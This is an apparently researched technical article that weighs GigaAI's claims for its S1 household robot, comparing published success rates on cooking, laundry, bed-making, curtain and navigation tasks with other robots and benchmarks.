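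On this estimate, GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at the food task and pi-0.5 in 10 of 20. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25, so the improvement is probably real. The perfect score for dishes is limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that normally succeeds three times in four would complete ten attempts in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

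Ye and colleagues name the food and dish tasks but do not define them, so it is also unclear what the robot had to do. "Food preparation and heating" may resemble the microwave routine that S1 performed in Wuhan. "Dish cleanup and washing" could mean loading a dishwasher or scrubbing a plate at the sink, and 100 per cent would be much more impressive for scrubbing. The sweeping task is clearer. Pictures show the PiPER arms using a brush to push loose material across a table, and H01 presumably did much the same.

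None of these tasks involves frying at a stove. Rice sweeping is probably the closest to stir-frying, since the robot uses a tool to move many loose pieces that it can't grip one by one. It is also GigaBrain-0.7's weakest result in the table, at about 11 successes in 24. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, had about 10 successes on the same robot. GigaBrain-0.7 did no better with PiPER arms, at 40 per cent, which suggests that the main problem is the difficulty of the task rather than H01's body.

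Without task-specific training, H01 did much worse. GigaAI tested the general model on three chores unlike those in its training data, including heating food in a microwave. The success rates were 30, 10 and 0 per cent, so microwave heating succeeded in at most 30 per cent of attempts. The trained food task, at 85 per cent, may have been a different one, but the gap gives some idea of how much task-specific training matters. A family whose microwave opens with a button instead of a handle might initially see a success rate closer to 30 per cent than 85.

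### Other robots that cook

Several other machines prepared food in front of reporters or the public in 2026. They differed most in how much of the work people did for them.

| Machine | Food | Setting | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 | Tomatoes and eggs, bread, milk | Company film, May | GigaAI says that S1 works independently, but has not said how it controlled the robot in the film |
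| Galbot G1 | Toast and drinks | World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | Galbot credits its own AI model |
| Xianglu's automated kitchen | Stir-fried shrimp | Product launch, Beijing, August | The test allowed no human help |
| Robam's automatic wok | Stir-fried prawns | Company research institute, September | People prepared the ingredients |

Galbot's demonstration is the closest to S1's breakfast, although it involved no frying. The two-armed G1 toasted bread and poured drinks under continuous interference, according to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026). Ye Yun claims that S1 also keeps working when someone deliberately disrupts it, but Galbot showed this in public. Gasgoo does not say how many times the G1 attempted the breakfast, and it explicitly rules out teleoperation only for another Galbot exhibit, a robot hand that rolls walnuts.

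Robots have fried food on film before. In early 2024 Mobile ALOHA, a low-cost mobile robot from Stanford, went viral for sautéing shrimp. Hickman (2024), writing for the university's news service, acknowledged that some of the tasks in the robot's videos were not autonomous. In autumn 2026 a robot stir-fried river snails at a promotional event for the cookware maker Aishida, but 中华网's *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026) does not specify how much of the dish the robot cooked by itself.

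The most complete cooking test was of 现炒方舟 ("fresh stir-fry ark"), an automated kitchen built around its own wok. Xianglu Robotics launched it in August with a cooking model that Securities Times' *首个基于真实厨房数据训练多模态烹饪AI基础模型发布* (2026) calls the first of its kind to learn from real kitchen data. A video blogger known as Tim set the rules at the launch. The machine had to fetch the ingredients, cook and plate them, wash the wok and deal with the waste, all without human help. It produced a shrimp dish that Tim praised, according to 新智元's *影视飓风Tim看呆！鸡排哥2小时做出八大菜系，AI首次长出“大厨大脑”* (2026). That account is enthusiastic to the point of advertising, and one dish at the maker's own event is little evidence of reliability. Still, Xianglu publicly set out the conditions of its test, which GigaAI has not done for the film of S1.

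A built-in wok makes the problem easier because the pan and the heater are always in the same place. CloudChef's sautéing was almost as fast as a human cook's in 2025, but it was slower at picking up and pouring ingredients, which suggests that handling food is harder to speed up than frying it. People have to prepare the ingredients for Robam's wok. Once the prawns and seasonings were ready, 诸 started the wok with a phone app, and it cooked a plate of prawns in three minutes and switched off the heat by itself.

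A household robot might not need to fry food in a kitchen with such a wok. It could wash, chop and load the ingredients, tasks that Robam still leaves to people, while the wok controlled the heat.

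## Laundry, bed-making and curtains

GigaAI's film shows S1 loading a washing machine, hanging up wet clothes and folding dry ones, all jobs that people still do themselves. It also shows the robot making a bed and opening curtains.

GigaAI has published success rates for only one of the five chores, folding, and it measured them on other robots. The only evidence for washer loading, bed-making and curtains is company footage. The evidence for hanging clothes is slightly stronger because S1 also did this at its debut in May, but GigaAI has not said how many attempts the robot made.

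### Why cloth is hard for robots

Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, three for each. A robot that has them can work out where the handle is, even if the handle is out of sight. Cloth has no fixed shape, so describing its position and shape takes many more numbers. Engineers who simulate a towel usually treat it as a grid of linked points. A towel 50 centimetres square, with a point every centimetre, has 51 × 51 = 2,601 points, so describing their positions takes 7,803 coordinates.

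Cloth is also hard to see in full, because a camera above a heap of washing sees only the top layer. The sleeve or hem that the robot needs may be underneath, or inside out. *GarmentLab*, by Lu, Wu and colleagues, attributes much of the difficulty of handling garments to their complicated motion and to their topology, meaning the tubes and holes that distinguish a shirt from a flat sheet.

Finally, every touch changes the cloth's shape, so replaying a recorded shirt-folding movement on another shirt can fail. If the first grip lands two centimetres off, the gripper may pick up two layers instead of one. The shirt then takes a shape that never occurred in the recording, and the next movement may miss the cloth. A robot that handles cloth has to look again after each short movement and choose the next one, which is what a VLA does with every new action chunk.

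Greater general intelligence does not seem to help much with handling cloth. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose AI models on 500 simulated tasks, which they had to solve by writing programs to move one or two robot arms. The four best models succeeded at 68 per cent of pick-and-place tasks but only 36 per cent of cloth tasks. The top two, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 81 per cent over the whole test, against 52 per cent for the next two, but led them by only 3 points on cloth tasks.

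All four failed to fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it along the diagonal, Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol left the layers out of line. Unlike them, GigaBrain learns movements from demonstrations instead of writing programs. Simulated cloth can also behave unrealistically, as Lu and colleagues found in earlier garment benchmarks, but the simulator alone cannot explain such a wide gap in performance between cloth and rigid objects.

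### Loading the washing machine

Loading requires the least precision of the laundry tasks, because clothes can go into the drum in any shape. S1 has to pinch some cloth in the basket, lift it out, move it through the machine's door and let go, then repeat until the basket is empty. Clamp grippers suit this task because they can hold cloth by almost any fold.

The last few items are harder. A sock lying flat on the bottom of the basket has no fold to pinch, and a shirt may come up tangled with another and drop on the floor. If a sleeve hangs out of the drum, it can catch in the door seal. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) sets a suitably strict standard for a related chore, in which a robot collecting a tablecloth must get all of it into a basket. Chen and Liu write only that in the film S1 loads the clothes, so a person may have added the detergent and started the machine.

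Results from other robots suggest that moving around a home is a bigger obstacle to doing laundry than handling cloth. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLA models, each trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, and gave each model 25 trials. Using a Franka, a single research arm, the models put a towel in a basket in 36 to 100 per cent of trials, with pi-0.5 succeeding in 96 per cent. The models also controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to load a washing machine in homes in Malaysia. None of them completed that task or any of the G1's four other tasks. On average, they met 13 to 23 per cent of the progress criteria.

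Loading should be easier for S1 than for the G1, which has to balance on two legs. But S1 must still park its base where it can reach both the basket and the drum. In GigaAI's closest published test, described in the GigaBrain-0 paper, Ye and colleagues trained a mobile robot with two PiPER arms on 378 demonstrations of moving a laundry basket. The robot had to find the basket, adjust its base and lift with both arms, but it did not have to handle the clothes. GigaBrain-0's success rate was 10 points higher than pi-0's.

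### Hanging a shirt on the balcony

eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) carries a photograph of S1 hanging a button-down shirt on a balcony laundry rack. A still picture cannot establish whether the robot put the shirt on the hanger itself or received it ready to hang.

An ordinary hanger is about 40 centimetres wide, roughly twice the width of a T-shirt's neck, so it has to go in at a slant, one end first, and then turn inside the shirt until both ends sit under the shoulders. While one gripper moves the hanger, the other must hold the collar open, which is harder when the shirt is wet because wet fabric tends to cling to itself. A person would spread the collar with several fingers, but S1 has only two jaws on each arm and can pinch just one part of the edge.

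A button-down shirt avoids most of this trouble because, when its front is undone, the robot can lay one shoulder over the hanger and then the other without threading anything through a hole. The shirt in the photograph was therefore one of the easier garments to hang.

*A Live-Stream Robotic Teamwork for Clothing Manipulation from Zero to Hero* (2025), a project from the University of Hong Kong's MMLab, describes a laboratory system in which two pairs of robot arms flatten, fold and hang clothes. The system can run for 24 hours without stopping. The team trained it on only about 20 hours of data and reports a success rate nearly 250 per cent higher than pi-0.5's. Because no rate can exceed 100 per cent, pi-0.5 must have succeeded in less than about 30 per cent of trials, so part of the gain reflects a low baseline. The comparison also does not separate hanging from folding.

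GigaAI calculates GigaBrain-0.7's progress tag by subtracting an earlier estimate of progress from a later one. The Hong Kong team, HKU MMLab, compared subtraction with a network that takes both moments as input, along with the current stage of the task, and predicts the improvement directly. The direct method produced steadier estimates and more successes. This makes sense for clothes because a shirt changes only slightly from one moment to the next, and the errors in two separate estimates can easily be larger than that change.

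Moving a garment that is already on a hanger is simpler, because the robot can hold the hanger instead of the cloth. In one task from *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (2025), a mobile robot opens a wardrobe, takes out a jacket on its hanger, lays it on a sofa bed and goes back to close the wardrobe. If a person had already put the shirt on a hanger in Wuhan, S1's task was closer to this one.

### Folding clothes

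Before a robot can fold a shirt from a heap, it has to spread the shirt out. One way is to lift the shirt by any point, let it hang, and look for a hem or the end of a sleeve. The second gripper takes hold there, and the arms move apart until the fabric between them is taut. Too little tension leaves wrinkles that make the folds crooked, and too much pulls the cloth out of the grippers. The robot then folds the shirt by bringing edges together and smoothing them down.

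eWeek reported that S1 folded clothes from a dryer and put them in a wardrobe in the model flat, but GigaAI took all its measurements on other machines. The best result came from PiPER arms after post-training. Ye and colleagues used the task to test what System 3's predicted images and progress estimates add.

| Version of GigaBrain-0.7 on PiPER arms | Success rate | Average score | Average time |
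|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 alone | 100% | 68.3% | 107 s |
| With predicted image | 100% | 81.7% | 83 s |
| With progress tag | 100% | 85.0% | 79 s |
| With both | 100% | 88.3% | 75 s |

The predictions cut the time by 30 per cent and raised the score, which GigaAI does not define precisely. System 1 alone averaged only 68.3 per cent even though every trial succeeded, so a trial could evidently succeed despite many faults. The time of 75 seconds is far shorter than the ten minutes or more per garment that eWeek mentions when discussing the robots' limitations.

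#### New colours and new garments

GigaAI's 2025 model, GigaBrain-0, folded laundry on an AgiBot G1 after training on 300 demonstrations. Its success rate was 30 percentage points higher than pi-0's. The company then tested whether the model could handle clothes of other colours. It recorded 50 demonstrations with only white garments and added copies that its video model had redrawn with different colours and textures. The robot tried ten garments five times each. Ye and colleagues measured a success rate of nearly 70 per cent when half of the training examples were redrawn copies, and above 80 per cent with larger shares.

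This saves work, because nobody had to fold a striped shirt to teach the robot. But the shirt in a redrawn video keeps its cut, so the experiment is good evidence about how the robot handles new colours and patterns, but weak evidence about how it handles a garment that has a different shape or starts out crumpled differently.

GigaAI also tested GigaBrain-0.7, without post-training, on folding randomly crumpled garments that were absent from its training data. Ye and colleagues show PiPER arms folding two such garments and Maker H01 folding one.

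The success rates are much less impressive. GigaAI tested each robot on three familiar and three unfamiliar chores, and both groups included folding clothes from a heap. The average fell from 63.3 per cent on familiar chores to 26.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones with PiPER arms, and from 58.3 to 13.3 per cent with H01. H01 scored at least 40 per cent on every familiar chore and at most 30 per cent on every unfamiliar one, so its folding must have got worse when the conditions changed. The PiPER arms did better, reaching 60 per cent on their best unfamiliar chore.

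This is GigaAI's most relevant published folding result for households, because every family owns clothes the robot has never seen, and they come out of the dryer in a heap. H01, the robot most like S1, failed at least 70% of the time under roughly those conditions. Post-training on a family's own clothes would probably help, but someone would have to provide the demonstrations.

#### The model and the data behind it

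Shirt folding also influenced GigaAI's choice of backbone, the vision-language network on which it builds System 1. The company compared three backbones on real robots but did not say which robot it used for each task. The version with PaliGemma 2 folded a shirt in 30 per cent of trials. The versions with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 failed every trial, although both were larger and Gemma 4 was slightly better at picking fruit.

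At GigaAI's usual 10 to 20 trials, 30 per cent means three to six successes. If two equally good models had ten trials each, a split as uneven as three successes to none would happen by chance about one time in five. With 20 trials each, a split as uneven as six to none would happen about one time in 50. The models also differed in size and image resolution, and Ye and colleagues warn against reading the test as a controlled comparison. The test gives GigaAI a reason to choose PaliGemma 2 but doesn't show that PaliGemma 2 is better for cloth in general.

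The way System 1 uses the backbone also affected shirt folding. Success fell from 30 per cent to zero with both alternative designs GigaAI tried for connecting the action expert.

GigaAI trained versions of the model on progressively larger shares of its robot recordings and tested them on handling fruit and folding crumpled clothes. Fruit handling improved smoothly as the data grew, but folding improved much more sharply, probably because a shirt takes far more shapes while being folded than an apple does while being moved to a bowl, and a small set of recordings leaves most of those shapes out. Recordings of people also helped. When GigaAI added handheld-gripper data and first-person video to 3,000 hours of robot recordings, the combination worked better than either addition alone.

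#### Getting out of a loop

Even a well-trained robot can get stuck if its model receives only the current image. For example, if the robot folds in a sleeve and the sleeve springs back out, the shirt looks as it did before, so the model will choose the same movement again, with the same result.

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, the robot without visual memory got stuck this way because it kept returning to a scene that resembled an earlier one. Recent frames show which actions the model has just tried, which it can't get from the current image alone.

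GigaBrain-0.7 merges recent frames into its representation of the current image and then discards them, so the rest of the network processes little more data than it would for a single image. During training, GigaAI randomly withheld some of the earlier frames so that the model would not depend on a fixed length of history. This short-term memory is suited to handling events such as a sleeve springing back, but it would not help the robot remember which drawer a family uses for socks.

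#### Folding by other teams

Other groups have reached high success rates by concentrating on one kind of garment. *Unfolding Robotics*, from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a two-armed robot that folds a random T-shirt with 90 per cent success. The team used eight robot set-ups and recorded about 131 hours of demonstrations for this one skill. In a GigaAI paper published three months before S1's unveiling, Wang and colleagues report a nearly perfect success rate on a single task, laundry folding, after the robot had learned from its own attempts.

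*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) reports 20 attempts to fold trousers. The robot completed the first fold 18 times and the second 14 times, and it put the trousers in place every time it finished the second fold, a success rate of 70 per cent. The six failures were attempts 4 to 6 and 18 to 20. Random slips would rarely cluster like that, so a particular pair of trousers or starting position probably caused them. A household robot with the same weakness might fold most of the wash but repeatedly fail on the same pair of trousers.

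### Making a bed

A double bed is 1.5 to 1.8 metres wide, too wide for a robot with human-sized arms to cover from one side. S1 would have to straighten the near side of a blanket and then drive round to the other. By contrast, a robot can lay a tablecloth on a coffee table by following the procedure in *RobotAgentBench*, which is to unfold the cloth in the air above the table, lower it, adjust it and let go.

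The robot could let go before driving, but then it would have to find the edge again from the far side. If it kept hold of a corner, every movement of the base would also pull the blanket unless the arm moved back by the same amount, so the wheels and arms would have to work together throughout. *MoDeSuite* (2025), a set of cloth-handling tasks for mobile robots, includes a similar problem, in which a robot has to cover the gap between two objects with fabric. The fabric can block the robot's view and get in the way of its body.

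The result also depends on how neat the bed has to be. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) scores a mobile two-armed robot out of five for making a partly unmade bed with two pillows at its foot. The robot earns points for pulling the blanket over the sheets and moving the pillows to the head of the bed, and further points if the blanket and pillows are very neat. It can therefore score three points while leaving the bed untidy.

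*RoboARC* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for two robot arms spreading a folded blanket on a table. The blanket must reach at least 95 per cent coverage, no point may be more than 30 millimetres above the table, and no edge may stretch by more than 15 per cent. GigaAI has published no such standard for the bed in its film.

GigaAI's closest measurement is for "couch tidying" on H01, one of the familiar chores in the test without post-training. The success rates for those chores were 40, 55 and 80 per cent. The company does not define the task, though, and a robot could tidy a couch by moving a few cushions. Figure AI's test in unfamiliar homes included beds, but its success rate also covers other chores, so it gives little idea of how often S1 would succeed.

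### Opening the curtains

A curtain is easier to handle than a loose sheet because it doesn't need unfolding, and the rail holds up its top edge and limits where it can go. The robot needs to find the leading edge, grip it and pull it along the rail, driving sideways if the window is wider than its reach.

The pull is less simple than it looks, because the robot holds the curtain well below the rail. As the gripper moves sideways, the fabric above it slants and pulls on the first glider, the small runner that carries the curtain. If the fabric has tension T and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the sideways part of the pull has to overcome the friction caused by the downward part:

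T sin θ > μT cos θ, or tan θ > μ

If the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 and the robot grips the curtain 1.2 metres below the rail, the gripper must move 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 metres sideways before the glider starts to move, and a little further if the curtain is heavy. Throughout that distance, the tension also tends to pull the cloth out of the jaws.

Slipping curtains are a known problem in tests with mobile robots. In the curtain task in *MoDeSuite*, a robot must move a hanging curtain aside with its arm and pass through the opening without a collision, but the curtain may slip from its grip. The researchers gave their robots ten real-world trials at each task. Passing through a curtain requires more careful driving than opening one at a window, but it doesn't require drawing the cloth all the way along a rail.

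Opening a drawer is roughly comparable to that part of the job, since a drawer also slides along a fixed path. After training on 100 demonstrations, the five models tested by Nguyen and colleagues, which did not include GigaBrain, opened a drawer with a Franka arm in 0, 0, 64, 80 and 100 per cent of trials. Success at even this simple movement can therefore depend heavily on the model. Unlike a drawer, a curtain has no rigid front, so S1 has to keep its grip on soft fabric across the whole width of the window.

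## Learning a home's layout and adapting when furniture moves

Almost every chore in S1's film, such as carrying washing to the balcony or food to the dining table, requires the robot to find its way around. According to China Daily, GigaAI's Ye Yun says S1 adapts to the layouts of different homes. When someone rearranges the furniture, the robot is supposed to perceive its surroundings again in real time, adjust its movements and finish the task. The blog Homecrux adds that S1 can scan a room's layout, but its post retells another site's article and gives no source for that detail. Neither account explains how the robot does this.

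"Mapping a home" can mean several abilities, and a robot can have any of them without the others. One is storing a floor plan and planning routes on it, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Another is remembering where things are kept, as a housekeeper remembers that the spare towels are in the hall cupboard. A third is avoiding obstacles by sight, as a person does when they walk round a chair in a flat they have never been in before.

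Suppose a family moves its sofa to the middle of the living room and its laundry basket from the bathroom to the bedroom while S1 is charging. The robot could steer around the sofa using only live camera images, but those would not show where the basket had gone. Without a floor plan, it might have to search for the bedroom too. Ye Yun's claim is mostly about reacting to live images, and does not establish whether S1 keeps a floor plan or remembers where a family stores its things.

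### Making a floor plan while driving

A robot in a new flat needs to know its position to map the rooms accurately, but it needs a map to work out its position. The usual solution is simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which the software estimates the map and the robot's position together and keeps correcting both.

The first estimate of position comes from counting wheel turns, and small errors in it add up. If the heading is wrong by one degree, a robot that drives five metres ends up about 9 centimetres to one side of its estimated position. That hardly matters in the middle of a room, but a gripper that relied on the estimate to reach for a door handle would miss.

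To correct the error, the robot measures its distance from walls and furniture with a laser scanner or depth camera, and the software looks for the position where those distances best fit the map so far. The biggest corrections come when the robot returns to a place it has already visited, which engineers call loop closure. If it circles the flat and returns to the front door with its position estimate off by 30 centimetres, the software spreads the correction over the whole loop, which also shifts the walls it drew along the way.

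### Why a moved sofa can stay on the map

The simplest map for driving is an occupancy grid. It divides the floor into small squares, often about 5 centimetres wide, and gives each square a probability *p* that something is standing there. The software usually stores this probability as log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L is zero when the chances are even, positive when the square is probably occupied and negative when it is probably empty. Log-odds let the software include a new reading by simple addition. If a reading is 70 per cent reliable, "occupied" adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and "empty" subtracts the same amount.

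After 20 "occupied" readings of a square under the sofa, L is about 16.9, or odds of 23 million to one that something is there. When the family moves the sofa, the robot needs 20 "empty" readings to get back to even odds, so engineers often cap L. The table shows the effect of capping it at ±3.5.

| "Empty" readings after the move | L without a cap | Chance the square is occupied | L with a cap | Chance the square is occupied |
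|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 | over 99.99% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 16.1 | over 99.99% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 4 | 13.6 | over 99.99% | 0.1 | 53% |
| 5 | 12.7 | over 99.99% | −0.7 | 32% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | −3.5 | 3% |

At ten readings a second, twenty readings may take only two seconds. But if the robot had spent ten minutes facing the sofa, it would have collected 6,000 readings, and without a cap it would need another ten minutes to undo them. The odds grow so large because the calculation treats every reading as independent evidence, although readings from the same spot tend to share the same errors. With the cap, however, five bad readings in a row, which a glass table might easily produce, would be enough to erase a real obstacle.

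A cap doesn't help until the robot's sensors cover the square again. If the family moves the sofa while S1 is in the kitchen, the map stays wrong until the robot returns. The map still marks the sofa's new position as free floor, which is the more dangerous error because the software may plan a route through it. Robots that drive with a stored map therefore normally also check live sensor readings and stop or steer round anything unexpected.

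### Rooms and furniture with names

To follow an order such as "put the cup on the desk", a robot needs a semantic map, which labels rooms, furniture and doors. An occupancy grid can't help with this, because it doesn't distinguish a desk from a wall.

The *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese student team makes a map for a Toyota robot that competes in household tasks. Each room and piece of furniture on the map has a name and an outline, stored as a list of corner coordinates. The software identifies the robot's room by checking which outline contains its position. A language model then turns a spoken order into a sequence of skills, such as moving, finding an object and grasping it.

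The team has to remake this map when furniture moves. Doing so by hand is slow, and Fumoto and colleagues warn that even a typing error in a label can make the robot behave unexpectedly. They instead scan the room with an iPhone or iPad using Apple's RoomPlan software, which approximates each piece of furniture as a box. Their own program then copies the names, positions and sizes into the map. This saves a lot of typing, but a person still has to notice that furniture has moved and rescan the room. The team has experience in this area, having won its league at the 2024 RoboCup in Eindhoven, along with an award for the smoothest and safest navigation.

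Ye Yun's claim implies that S1 can adapt to a rearranged living room without the family having to rescan it or call GigaAI.

### Noticing that something has moved

Several research groups are trying to make robots update their maps without help. *DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that starts work in an unfamiliar place with no map. As it explores, it fills a three-dimensional grid with points from a depth camera. Each occupied cell stores when the robot last saw it and a list of numbers that encodes what was there, so the software can search the grid for objects by description, such as "red mug".

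The robot deletes old points by a geometric rule. Suppose a stored point lies at a distance *d* from the camera, and the camera now measures a distance *D* to the nearest surface in the same direction. The software removes the point if

0 < d < min(3, D + ε)

where the distances are in metres and ε is a small tolerance. For example, the map may contain a chair 1.5 metres away, while the camera now measures 2.8 metres to the wall behind it. A chair would block that view, so it must have gone, and the software deletes it. If someone has put a large box one metre from the camera instead, the chair stays on the map, because the robot can't tell what is behind the box.

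A single clear view is enough to remove the chair, whereas the capped grid needed five readings. However, one bad depth measurement can probably also delete something that is still there. The three-metre limit reduces this risk, since depth cameras are noisier at long range, but the robot has to come that close before it can correct the map.

Yan and colleagues also deal with the shifts caused by loop closure. If a correction moves one of the robot's recorded viewpoints by more than 10 centimetres or turns it by more than 5 degrees, the software can redraw the objects the robot saw from there. When more than two-thirds of the recorded viewpoints have changed that much, it rebuilds the whole map. Without these updates, a mug might stay at its old coordinates after the table under it had shifted on the map.

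Before the robot drives to an object, the software retrieves the best-matching image from its memory, and a multimodal language model checks whether the image shows the object. In four laboratory scenes where things moved during the task, the robot succeeded in 55 to 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for an earlier system, DynaMem. Updating the map took about half a second. These results are encouraging for finding a mug that someone has moved, but they are weaker evidence about furniture because the experiments focused on moving the objects the robot had to fetch.

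*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of the sofa. It deals with places where most things stay still while the robot is watching but may shift between its visits. For each mapped object, the software keeps an estimate *v*, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is that the object is still where the map puts it. Two parameters, α and β, determine the estimate and its uncertainty:

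average of v = α / (α + β)

variance of v = αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]

In an invented example, a wardrobe with α = 18 and β = 2 and a folding chair with α = 1.8 and β = 0.2 both have an average of 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.07 for the wardrobe but 0.17 for the chair, so the robot should check the chair again sooner. Observations that match the map usually raise the average and reduce the uncertainty, while mismatches do the opposite. If the average falls below a threshold, the software treats the object as changed and rebuilds that part of the map. It also considers whether an object of that type is likely to move.

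The robot actively looks for changes. While the base drives along the planned path, the arm points its camera at doubtful spots nearby, such as the far side of a blind corner. Driving has priority, so the arm can't pull the base far off course for a better view. Qian and colleagues found that this made the map more consistent and the driving less risky than when the robot looked around passively or chose where to look without considering its route. But they took those measurements in static scenes and only demonstrated the method in scenes they changed, so how reliably it copes with moved furniture is still uncertain.

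### Remembering what is in the cupboards

A map based only on what a robot sees can't show what is behind a closed door. In *MessyMem*, Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues (2026) built a memory that also records what a robot learns by handling things. It begins as a list of objects and their positions. After each action, a vision-language model examines a series of images from the attempt and adds the result to that object's entry, such as that a drawer contains scissors or a cabinet is locked. The model uses a series because a locked cabinet and a missed handle can look the same in the final image. The system also saves selected photographs and links them to the objects, so the robot can later find a cup by the name printed on it.

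The researchers tested the memory in simulated kitchens and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The robot earned partial credit for unfinished tasks. In the longest test, it worked through 25 tasks over more than three hours in a kitchen with ten cabinets and more than 60 objects and fixtures.

| What the robot remembered | Locked cabinets | Picking from clutter | 25 tasks in a row |
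|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and positions | 50% | 49% | 49.1% |
| The same, plus photographs | 43% | 51% | 47.9% |
| The same, plus results of its actions | 88% | 58% | 65.2% |
| All of these | 99% | 84% | 80.0% |

Photographs added almost nothing until the robot had also recorded the results of its actions, probably because a photograph of a closed cabinet doesn't show whether it is locked. RoboEXP, the best of the earlier memory systems in the comparison, scored 51.1 per cent on the 25 tasks.

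This kind of memory would be valuable to S1, which has to put clothes in the right wardrobe and dishes in the right cupboard. New observations replace any entries they contradict, so the robot could recover after a family reorganised its kitchen. But the tests made navigation easier than it would be in a real home. Each one began with a set tour past the cabinets, drawers and counters, and when Banwasi and colleagues used a real robot, printed markers on the walls helped it work out its position.

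### Adding a map to a vision-language-action model

DREAM and MessyMem give their maps to planning software that chooses among separate skills. GigaBrain produces movements directly from images, so its network would need the map in a form it could use. Kim, Pak and colleagues (2026) tried this with pi-0.5 in *SERF*.

Their map consists of points in space, each with a list of numbers that describes what is there. The robot's own body is in the map too, which makes it easier for the network to relate an object's position to the gripper's. The software condenses the map into eight summaries. Three cover the area within 1, 2 and 4 metres of the base, and two cover the half-metre around each gripper. The other three describe the robot, its surroundings and the whole scene. The network receives these summaries along with the usual camera images.

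When an object moves, the software tracks recognisable spots on it from one image to the next, calculates a single shift and rotation, and applies them to all the object's points. This works for a chair but would work badly for a blanket, which bends as it moves.

On three long household tasks in simulation, the map raised average progress from 44.0 to 58.7 per cent. In unvisited regions, where the camera-only model did worst, progress rose from 28.0 to 51.0 per cent. The robot also took more direct routes and could go back for objects it had dropped. A model like GigaBrain can therefore benefit from a map, at least in simulation.

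However, Kim and colleagues' method needs observations of the home before the task begins, and it tracks objects only while the robot is watching them. Qian and colleagues point out that tracking from image to image is less effective when the change happens between visits. S1 would face this problem if a family moved the sofa while the robot was charging.

### What GigaBrain perceives and remembers

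DREAM, MessyMem and SERF all rely on depth images to place objects in space, as did GigaAI's first model, GigaBrain-0. GigaBrain-0.7 probably judges distance from ordinary colour images instead, since Ye and colleagues, in their account of it, mention depth as an input only when discussing GigaBrain-0.

Where recordings included depth measurements, GigaAI used them to produce training questions about which objects were near each other, which were hidden behind others, and where there was free space. On eight tests of spatial understanding, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 0.52, against 0.39 for the next-best of the six robot models in the comparison. The tests used still images, so they measure how well the model understands a view of a room, but not whether it can find its way to another room.

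GigaBrain-0.7's short-term visual memory blends recent frames into the current image and then discards them, so it is also very different from a map. If each image took 256 tokens (units of data), blending seven earlier frames into the current one would leave the rest of the network with 256 tokens to process instead of 2,048. The memory helps when an arm briefly hides a cup from the camera.

But this memory has no coordinates and covers only a short time. Once S1 has driven from the kitchen to the balcony, the memory probably no longer holds any frames from the kitchen, including those that showed where the robot left the basket. Ye and colleagues describe no stored map of a home that could make up for this.

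S1 could still have such a map in separate software, as many mobile robots do. GigaBrain would then control the arms while a SLAM program drove the base. GigaBrain may also drive the base itself, since GigaAI's training data format has a field for the base's speed alongside the movements of the arms, head and waist. S1 could then learn routes from demonstrations, as it learns to fold a shirt. The robots in the Wuhan model flat had trained there for almost a month, long enough to learn the way from the refrigerator to the microwave without a map. A robot that learned routes this way might navigate well in the flat where it trained but get lost in another.

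Ye Yun's description fits either design. A visitor could learn more by moving the laundry basket to another room while S1 was elsewhere, then asking it to do the washing. If the robot drove straight to the basket's old position and searched from there, it would probably have a lasting record of the home, either a map or a trained route. Moving the sofa into its path as well would test whether it could leave that route and return to it.

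### Results in unfamiliar conditions

Simulated tests suggest that GigaBrain-0.7 copes well when only the surroundings change. GigaAI trained one model on tidy scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, then tested it in both tidy and randomly varied scenes. It succeeded in 66.8 per cent of trials in the tidy scenes and 67.9 per cent in the varied ones. Pi-0.5 succeeded in 70.7 per cent of trials in the tidy scenes but 46.0 per cent in the varied ones.

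The robots in RoboTwin don't drive anywhere, though. On EBench, which includes tasks that combine driving with handling objects, GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time and pi-0.5 28.1 per cent. On RoboColiseum, a benchmark that reconstructs real scenes in simulation, GigaBrain-0.7 scored lowest on spatial reasoning, at 0.47, with its other three scores between 0.61 and 0.82. Its spatial score was still the highest on the leaderboard in mid-August.

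On a real robot, unfamiliar conditions made a much bigger difference. Maker H01's average fell from 58.3 per cent on familiar chores to 13.3 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With 20 trials of each of the three chores in a set, that would mean a fall from 35 successes in 60 to 8 in 60. The drop is probably far too large to be luck.

The gap may exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity, however, because the two sets contained different chores. The familiar set was folding crumpled clothes, tidying a couch and throwing away rubbish. The unfamiliar set was folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave, which may be harder than tidying a couch. GigaAI did not test H01 on the same chore before and after moving the furniture.

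Ye and colleagues observe that the model generalises better when the basic interaction stays the same, and worse when the objects, scene and task all change at once. This suggests that S1 would have more trouble in a new home than in a rearranged one, so the 13.3 per cent is more of a warning about new homes. In a new home, the rooms, cupboards, washing machine and clothes are all unfamiliar. When the family later moves its sofa, the washing machine still opens the same way, and the robot mainly needs a different route.

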